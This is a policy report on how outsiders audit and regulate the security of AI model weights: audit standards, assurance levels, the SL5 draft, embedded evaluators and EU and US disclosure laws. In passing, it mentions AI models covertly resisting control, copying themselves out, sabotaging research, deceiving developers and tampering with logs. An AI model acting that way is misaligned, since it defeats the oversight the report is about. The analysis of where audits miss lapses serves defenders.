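A SOC 2 report is an attestation, a signed opinion from an independent accounting firm on a company's stated controls, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year. The auditor tests this on samples, for instance by picking 25 people who left the company and checking that it closed their accounts.

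ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An auditor mainly checks whether the company has a working system for identifying risks, choosing controls and correcting failures. The standard lists 93 controls, and a company can leave some out if it justifies the decision.

| | SOC 2 Type 2 | ISO 27001 |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the company's stated controls work throughout the period? | Does the company have a working system for managing security risks? |
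| Who sets the scope | The company, which describes the system and may add topics such as privacy to the compulsory one, security | The company, which decides which offices, teams and systems to include |
| Who carries out the review | An accounting firm that the company hires | A certification body that the company hires |
| How long it lasts | It covers a past period, so companies usually repeat it every year | Three years, with yearly checks |
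| Who may read it | Customers and others with a good reason, usually under a confidentiality agreement | Anyone the company shows the certificate to; the detailed findings normally stay private |

The scope matters most for model weights. Customers mainly want to know whether their data is safe, so a company has good reason to include the service they use and little reason to include the cluster where it trains its next model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting mistake a "boundary mismatch". An auditor may correctly find that a company protects its public service well, while its weight storage is much more exposed.

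Neither document shows which attackers the company could stop. A company can pass both reviews with defences that would keep out opportunistic criminals but not a crime syndicate targeting the company.

Sampling is also better at finding frequent lapses than rare ones. Suppose a company approved access to its weights 500 times in a year and skipped the required second approval once. An auditor who checked 25 of the 500 approvals at random would miss the lapse 95% of the time. One lapse in 500 is a good record by most standards, but a single lapse may be enough for someone to steal the weights.

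Microsoft's cloud services already had both kinds of document in 2023, when hackers used a stolen signing key to read government email. Nobody had asked the auditors whether a foreign intelligence service could get in, so the breach doesn't mean they did their job badly.

A SOC 2 Type 2 report can still be good evidence of implementation. A company could include its weight storage in the audit's scope, have the auditor test the two-person approval rule over a year, and disclose publicly that it had done so. Readers would then know that an independent auditor had checked whether the rule was followed in practice, which is more than they know about most controls on weights today.

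### What a penetration test adds

A penetration tester looks for a way in instead of working through a list of controls. The tester can combine weaknesses that would each look minor in an audit, such as an old password, an overly broad permission and an unmonitored connection. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues think adversarial testing should be a core part of security audits. They also note that testers and companies can fix problems together as they go, instead of treating the test as pass or fail.

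The result of a security test means little unless readers know how the test was run. "The testers did not reach the weights" could describe two people who spent a week attacking from the internet, or ten people who spent three months with an engineer's login.

A public summary could safely give those rules. A company might report that six outside testers spent eight weeks trying to copy a dummy weights file, starting with an ordinary researcher's account, and that the rules excluded bribery and physical break-ins. It might add that the testers reached the file in the sixth week, but staff noticed and cut them off before they copied a tenth of it. A thief would learn that a route once existed, which is little help if the company has since closed it. The summary should leave out the route, the alarm settings and anything the company has not yet repaired.

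A company that expected to publish the results of a security test would have a reason to set easy rules for it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose the measures and criteria themselves, which would help prevent this. For example, an auditor could insist that the testers start with a stolen employee account, because many criminals start that way.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues reviewed how outsiders were assessing AI companies at the end of 2025. Most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. They usually tested models once, under private contracts, and paid little attention to how the companies were run. They also depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

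The paper sorts the risks auditors should cover into four categories: misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence. Brundage and colleagues consider information security the only category fully covered by the companies' own policies, yet most outside assessments are about models.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The last column below gives this report's judgement of what an audit at each level could establish about how well weights are protected, based on what they say auditors could detect.

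| Level | Access | Duration | Rough cost | What it could support about security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Several versions of a model, a few internal documents about it, and the company's written assurances | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | That no glaring gap is visible in the documents |
| AAL-2 | Security documents, records of decisions and past incidents, interviews across departments | Months | $1 million or more | That the controls the auditors sampled exist and work as described |
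| AAL-3 | Any system, process or decision, all relevant staff, and internal messages about safety and security | Several years | Several million dollars a year | That the company's important protections are what it says they are |
| AAL-4 | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice and several independent audit teams | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | The same, even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors |

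An assurance level measures the auditor's confidence in the findings, not the strength of the security. An auditor working at AAL-3 could conclude with great confidence that a company's weights are easy to steal. A full security claim therefore needs two labels, one for the attacker the security can withstand and one for the audit's assurance level, such as "SL3, confirmed at AAL-3".

AAL-3 is probably the lowest level that could support a company's claim that it can withstand organised criminals. At AAL-2, auditors assume that the areas they sampled are representative, but a thief will look for an area that isn't. At AAL-3, they verify all the important parts of the company's security directly. The audit would still need serious penetration tests to show how well the protections hold up under attack. It would also be weaker evidence that the company can withstand leading states, because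 AAL-3 auditors assume that nobody has compromised the hardware supply chain or the monitoring systems, and leading intelligence agencies might try to compromise either.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was already possible and AAL-2 would be possible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but were very unsure about both. Several of the contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies and would be natural candidates to do the audits.

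The most familiar objection is that an auditor who depends on a client's fees may go easy on the client. Enron and Wirecard both collapsed in accounting scandals that their auditors had failed to stop. To address this, Brundage and colleagues require that someone other than the audited company fund AAL-3 audits. They also want a public body to supervise auditors and be able to withdraw their accreditation.

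Under their proposal, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refused access without an adequate reason, as financial auditors may do when a client withholds records. A company could still keep its alarm settings from the public, but it could not expect a clean report if it kept them from the auditor.

### A draft checklist for SL5

Auditors also need a standard to audit against. RAND's lists of measures are a start, though RAND says they are not a complete standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft of a standard for the highest level, SL5. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, whose technical group has grown to 100 people. The task force wants companies to be able to implement SL5 within six months of deciding to.

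The draft builds on SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The draft is an "overlay", which lists only what SL5 adds or changes, in ten groups of controls ranging from access and staff vetting to suppliers. An auditor who knows the catalogue can go straight to the differences. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) notes that NIST has matched the catalogue's controls to those in ISO 27001, so some evidence from other audits may also be reusable.

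The table gives some of the main requirements and suggests how an auditor might check them.

| Area | Requirement in the draft | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Network | No connection to outside networks; weights in isolated "enclaves" with a physical limit on how fast data can leave | Measure the fastest possible transfer out of an enclave |
| Buildings | Entrances that stop one person from following another in; shielding against signals that equipment gives off | Inspect the site and measure the signals outside it |
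| Machines | AI chips that decrypt data only inside the chip and run only authorised code | Try to run unauthorised code |
| Staff | Five levels of vetting, and two people present in the most sensitive areas | Compare entry logs with vetting records |
| Suppliers and data | Tests of components for tampering; isolation of outside data until software and people have screened it | Insert a harmless test item and see whether staff catch it |

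A checklist matters more at SL5 than at lower levels because nobody can stage a realistic attack at that level. A company could hire people to imitate a criminal gang, but not the attacker described in the draft, which has the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware, and leaves many other necessary controls to later versions. It doesn't yet include measures aimed specifically at AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out of the developer's systems. Some of the equipment it calls for doesn't exist yet. For example, the draft calls for the AI chip to protect itself, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor for part of their memory protection.

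Thiergart and colleagues also doubt whether anyone can reliably detect malicious training data from a capable attacker. The draft therefore requires companies to isolate the data and invest in research. An auditor could confirm that a company had done both without knowing whether the data was safe, so a company could meet both requirements and still fail to stop an attacker.

Another open question is whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand attack by a leading state. If they can't, companies would have to move large amounts of data between sites on encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train one model at several sites. An auditor who required disks today would impose a very expensive precaution that may prove unnecessary.

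The staffing rules create a problem for auditors because anyone who enters the most sensitive areas without an escort needs the company's highest level of vetting. The company would therefore be vetting its own auditor. The draft also makes the company's chief security officer or a site manager responsible for accrediting each building. That may be practical for a first version, but an outside auditor should not treat this accreditation as independent evidence.

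Few people know enough to audit at this level, and many of them already work for the companies. Five of the 19 people thanked by name in the draft worked at Anthropic or OpenAI. Their help probably made the requirements more realistic, but they could not audit their own employers. Government specialists with security clearances could do these audits instead, and Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-4 audits to need government involvement. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting is adequate for SL5.

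NIST is working on its own overlays. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and was still asking for comments on an outline for predictive AI in early 2026.

### Outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic promises to show every section of its Risk Reports to at least one outside reviewer, and to remove only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights. It says it will not remove material merely because it is sensitive or might leak. A reviewer of the August 2026 report should therefore be able to read the non-public caveats to six security controls.

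Reviewers are not allowed to reveal confidential information, but they can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal it. They can also say whether a redaction hides something important to their disagreement with the company. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days.

The main weakness is that a full review is compulsory only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are so extensive that outsiders can't judge the overall risk. Anthropic's chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust decides whether the redactions go that far. A review that the trust requests may stay private.

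Anthropic requires reviewers to have experience testing models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, but it doesn't require them to know anything about computer security. A reviewer could be very good at judging a biology test and not know whether an exception in a network's defences is serious. Anthropic can split a report between reviewers with different expertise, so it could give the security appendix to a specialist, but the policy doesn't require it to.

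Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review could establish that Anthropic published its reports on time, but not that its controls would prevent theft.

METR has done most of the published reviews. For a pilot review in 2025, it received internal documents and written answers and interviewed important employees. Brundage and colleagues count METR's work on Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. In March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted report on a later model (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). None of these reviews was intended to audit weight security, and neither was METR's review of the section on automated research.

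### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same. Altman spoke of "employee-like access". An evaluator with such access could watch a model during training and talk to staff, instead of testing a finished product.

AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, no payment that depends on their findings, and no other significant business with the companies they assess. More than 100 researchers and other specialists quickly signed it.

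Anthropic's first choice, the consulting firm Accenture, does not clearly meet the last condition. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic for its survival, but it has an obvious interest in keeping a business partner happy.

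Money is probably not the main obstacle. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's share alone would average at least $200 million a year, many times the few million that Brundage and colleagues estimate for even the most demanding audit. But the announced work covers testing models, their alignment and their safeguards, not the protection of weights.

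The companies and evaluators then argued over who would control what the evaluators published. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing two people familiar with the talks, reports that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it wanted only to remove confidential information and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

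On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish its risk assessments.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their assignments were narrower than Altman's promise had suggested:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models covertly resist control and whether anyone would notice.
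- METR is looking for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and plans to test its monitoring of models.
- Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own tests of alignment.
- Goodfire studies the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

None of these assignments is about protecting weights from theft. METR's test of the monitoring might show whether OpenAI would notice a model trying to copy itself out, but it wouldn't show whether a criminal could break in.

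Critics objected mostly to the limits on access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security reasons. This rule is sensible for a team studying alignment but would defeat the purpose of a security audit.

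Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the arrangements fall short of Altman's pledge. That seems right, since few employees need permission to talk to most of their colleagues.

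Embedding reviewers also creates security risks. METR reported two incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. A reviewer who held a company's security plans would be a far more attractive target. Brundage and colleagues suggest keeping such material on the company's premises or on devices it monitors, and dividing it so that no reviewer has all of it.

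Having a reviewer work on site reduces the risk that the reviewer's organisation will leak the material, but it adds another insider. An evaluator with access to the systems that process the weights would be in the group that Anthropic excluded from ASL-3 in 2025. This is a good reason to vet evaluators and limit their access, but a weaker reason to refuse them, because a company that already trusts hundreds of employees adds little risk by admitting a few more people under close supervision.

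By the end of November 2026, neither company had announced an embedded evaluator for weight security. Anthropic had set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support evaluators' access, funding and independence. The METR team may still learn something about security during its work. Anyone with an ordinary employee's access can find out which sensitive systems that access reaches, and METR could publish the answer in general terms without describing any controls.

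## What laws require companies to disclose, and to whom

Anthropic and OpenAI invited their embedded evaluators and chose what the evaluators would examine, but a law can require companies to disclose information whether or not they want to. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 already require developers to disclose some information about how they protect model weights. New York's RAISE Act will require this from 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 from 2028.

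| Law | What the company must say about security | What it must say about deployment safeguards | Who receives it | What the company may hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for companies that follow the Code of Practice | Which attackers it aims to stop, its measures, and how they achieve the aim | Its measures, why they are good enough, and their limits | The EU's AI Office in full; the public gets a summary where necessary | From the AI Office, only what national security law requires; from the public, anything that would weaken the protections or reveal sensitive business information |
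| California SB 53 | How it protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering | How it reduces catastrophic risk, with a summary of risk assessments for each new model | The public | Whatever it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, "in detail" | The same, "in detail" for the framework | The public | The same |
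| Illinois SB 315 | The same as California, plus a yearly audit | The same as California, plus a yearly audit | The public and the state get redacted versions; the auditor gets everything it reasonably needs | The same, but not from the auditor |

The main duties in the three state laws apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU's security duty applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones.

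### Europe's confidential reports

The AI Act itself is brief about security. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), developers of models with systemic risk must protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyber threats. They must also run adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data but has no similar rule for security.

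Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, and a company can show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks each company to set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its measures should stop. These must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. The chapter lists measures for reaching the goal, such as keeping a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypting the weights, vetting staff and commissioning outside security reviews. A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

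The company still decides how ambitious its security goal is. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, suggests RAND's SL3 for a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself. But METR points out that the Code does not require that level for such a model, so two companies with equally dangerous models could set different goals. The Code also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already available to download, which is sensible because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

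Before a company puts a model on the EU market, it sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The security half of the report describes the Security Goal, the security measures and how they meet the goal. It also has to justify any departure from the listed measures. The deployment half is similar, and includes the limits of the safeguards. In principle, an official who reads both halves should therefore learn roughly as much about the security standard as about the deployment standard.

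The public gets much less information. The Code requires companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the summaries give high-level descriptions of the protections. A company could meet this requirement with a security section no more informative than the ones companies already publish. An official who had read the full version could not tell anyone what was missing, because the Act makes the information confidential.

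### The Commission's first questions

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models and order a company to reduce a risk, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

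The Commission sent its first requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had reported the requests by 26 August.

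Reports also differ on how many companies had to answer questions about security. Mondaq describes one set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data, and another, about safety and security, to an undisclosed number of companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, reportedly confirmed that these included developers of some of the most advanced models. Arab 48 says more than 30 companies replied about safety and security, but it has probably combined the two sets.

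The Commission asked for evidence of how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*. It also asked what access developers gave outside evaluators, what they did about the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitored a model's use after release.

Mondaq describes the requests to model developers as legally binding, and says the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one or gives a misleading answer. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". That title makes them sound optional, as simple requests are for certain AI systems.

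On 11 October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. It had not named the companies, and Arab 48 reported no finding that any of them had broken the law. The public knows roughly what the Commission asked but does not know how the companies answered.

If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. Testing would help it judge deployment safeguards but wouldn't show whether somebody could steal the model. Mondaq mentions inspections of a company's premises only for AI systems, including products that a developer builds on its own model. Officials might be able to inspect a developer's chat service on site, but it is unclear whether they could also ask to see how the company stores its weights. The Commission may therefore have to rely mostly on the company's own documents to assess weight security.

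### What California and New York make public

*California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to write, follow and publish a framework describing how they secure unreleased weights against theft or modification by "internal or external parties". It makes no exception for privileged insiders, but it doesn't require a particular level of protection. A company could probably comply by explaining that it doesn't yet defend against its most trusted engineers, much as Anthropic did in 2025.

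For deployment, the framework has to explain how the company reduces catastrophic risks and how it uses outsiders to assess whether its measures work. The company must also publish a report with each new model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The report does not have to include a new account of how the company secures the model's weights, though the company could include one among the "other steps" it took under its framework. If it doesn't, readers have to wait for a change to the framework, which the company must review only once a year.

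The same rule on redactions applies to everything a developer publishes under the law. A developer that removes material must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the full text for five years, but the law does not require it to send that text to the state. The full text is therefore most useful after something has gone wrong, when investigators could compare it with what the developer told the public.

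Redactions hide more about security than about deployment, because outsiders can still test a model's safeguards. One practitioner quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* expected companies to redact their frameworks more heavily than their reports on individual models, because frameworks deal more with risk assessment and cybersecurity.

SB 53 makes it riskier for companies to exaggerate their security in public. It prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they implement their frameworks, except statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A company that claims to require two-person approval for access to its weights, knowing that it doesn't, could be breaking the law. Readers therefore have some reason to trust specific claims more than before, although the legal risk may also lead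 lawyers to make those claims less specific.

An earlier version of California's bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to another analysis for the California Legislature. They made assessments of risks from internal model use confidential, with summaries going to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

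New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's text, but requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. Under that wording, a company would find it harder to defend a single paragraph about taking security seriously, although it could still redact the details. The state's attorney general can sue a company for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A company's failure to follow its own framework counts as a violation.

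New York could also demand more later. An office in its Department of Financial Services will implement the law and can make further rules on reporting and publication. The Act specifically mentions having companies send their frameworks to the office. It does not specify whether the office could require unredacted copies, from which the state would learn much more about security.

### Whether a company must report stolen weights

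Under the Code of Practice, a company has five days to make an initial report to the AI Office after learning of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. The Code counts copying model weights as such a breach, even if no one has been hurt.

The American states set a much higher threshold for reporting. In California, New York and Illinois, unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a criminal group copied the weights of a company's best model and the company noticed the next day, it would probably have nothing to report under these definitions until somebody used the stolen copy to injure a person or cause a catastrophe. A company listed on a stock exchange might separately have to tell its investors.

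New York's law originally listed unauthorised access to the weights as an example of a reportable incident, even if nobody was injured, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The legislature then replaced that version with a less strict one, closer to California's. This was a significant loss, because the state is most useful to the victims of a theft before the thief does any harm. Police could look for the copy, and other companies could check whether the same people had attacked them.

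The definition does cover some cases without injuries. A company must report a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The log tampering by OpenAI's agents might have qualified, depending on how officials judged the risk.

When a report is required, companies have 15 days to file it in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. All three states exempt the reports from public records requests but will publish yearly summaries that don't identify the companies. The first summary is due from California in 2027. Because of the injury requirement, a summary could list no thefts of model weights even if several companies' weights were stolen that year.

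### How far the Illinois audits reach

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (originally SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The Act does not explicitly require auditors to examine weight security, but the audit must cover the whole section on frameworks. That section requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, which must describe how they secure their weights. On a plain reading, the audit must therefore include weight security.

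The audit tests whether the company followed its framework, not whether the framework was adequate. An auditor can check the records if the framework promises that two people must approve every request for access to the weights, but can confirm very little if it promises only "appropriate access controls". The law therefore gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, at least until New York's requirement for detail begins to counteract this. Companies will probably write one framework for all three states, so Illinois auditors may benefit from the detail New York requires.

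Other parts of the law could be stronger. The auditor only has to decide whether the company "substantially" complied, so a company may pass despite a rare lapse that a thief could exploit. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety, but the law doesn't mention experts in computer security.

The Act gives auditors access to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act, but the company can make them read it on site and forbid them to take notes or copies. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it isn't clear whether Anthropic's joint business group with Accenture would count as one.

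Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It makes the redactions itself and sends the redacted version to the state (DLA Piper, 2026). Officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act applies the same redactions to what they see. A private auditor would therefore ordinarily know more about a company's security than the state of Illinois does. However, the Act also exempts any "unredacted version" in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain one occasionally.

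The report must explain the auditor's methods, what kind of information the auditor saw and any material failure to comply, so readers should still learn something new. Even a heavily redacted copy might show whether anyone tested the controls on the model weights or only read about them.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 could bring in outside auditors sooner. The Associated Press reported that month that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. But the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, and it gives neither the government nor the public a legal right to see the auditor's findings. Assuming the companies would obey both, the accord therefore adds much less than the Illinois law.

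### Regulators in place of the public

The European rules mainly give a regulator information about companies' security. The American laws do this much less. California and New York receive confidential summaries about the internal use of models, but no full account of how companies protect their weights. Most of that information stays with the company or, in Illinois, goes to its auditor.

The laws slightly narrow the gap in what the public knows about security. When Wang and colleagues looked for evidence on weight security in 2024, eleven of sixteen companies scored zero. A large developer covered by SB 53 must now publish something on the subject, and it risks a penalty if it lies. But the laws don't require anyone to publish the results of a simulated theft, the kind of evidence outsiders most lack.

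There is a good case for giving the details only to regulators. Officials can then read about a control setting or an unrepaired fault without thieves reading about it too. The AI Office can compare several developers' answers to the same question and notice if one has no defence against insiders. It can then order that company to improve, which the public could not do even with the same information. Companies may also be more candid in private. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their models' break-ins before telling the public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

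The arrangement works only if the regulator understands what it reads. The AI Office added 38 staff before enforcement began, and it can draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts. Their work ranges from copyright to biological weapons, and the number who could judge the security of a computing cluster is not public. Reports under SB 315 go to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general. New York's financial regulator is probably better prepared than either, because it has supervised the cybersecurity of banks for years.

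Regulators also have to keep the information safe. A thief who broke into the AI Office could learn about the defences of several leading developers at once. Such a breach is plausible, since hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key in 2023 to read the email of senior American officials. In May 2026, a reporter asked the Commission how it would protect any access a company gave it to a powerful model. Its spokesman promised the necessary precautions but gave no specifics, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

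The risk is a reason to limit what regulators store, but not a good reason to keep them uninformed. Regulators could read the most sensitive documents at the company's offices, as Illinois auditors may have to, and store only their own conclusions.

A harder problem is that the public can't tell whether the regulator is doing its job. If the Commission reads the replies and takes no action, it may have found good security everywhere, failed to understand the answers, or decided not to confront a company whose cooperation it needs. The Commission could make its work easier to judge by publishing totals, such as how many developers had tested their defences with a simulated theft and how many of those tests had succeeded. With only a handful of developers, it would have to choose the totals carefully to avoid identifying the weakest one.
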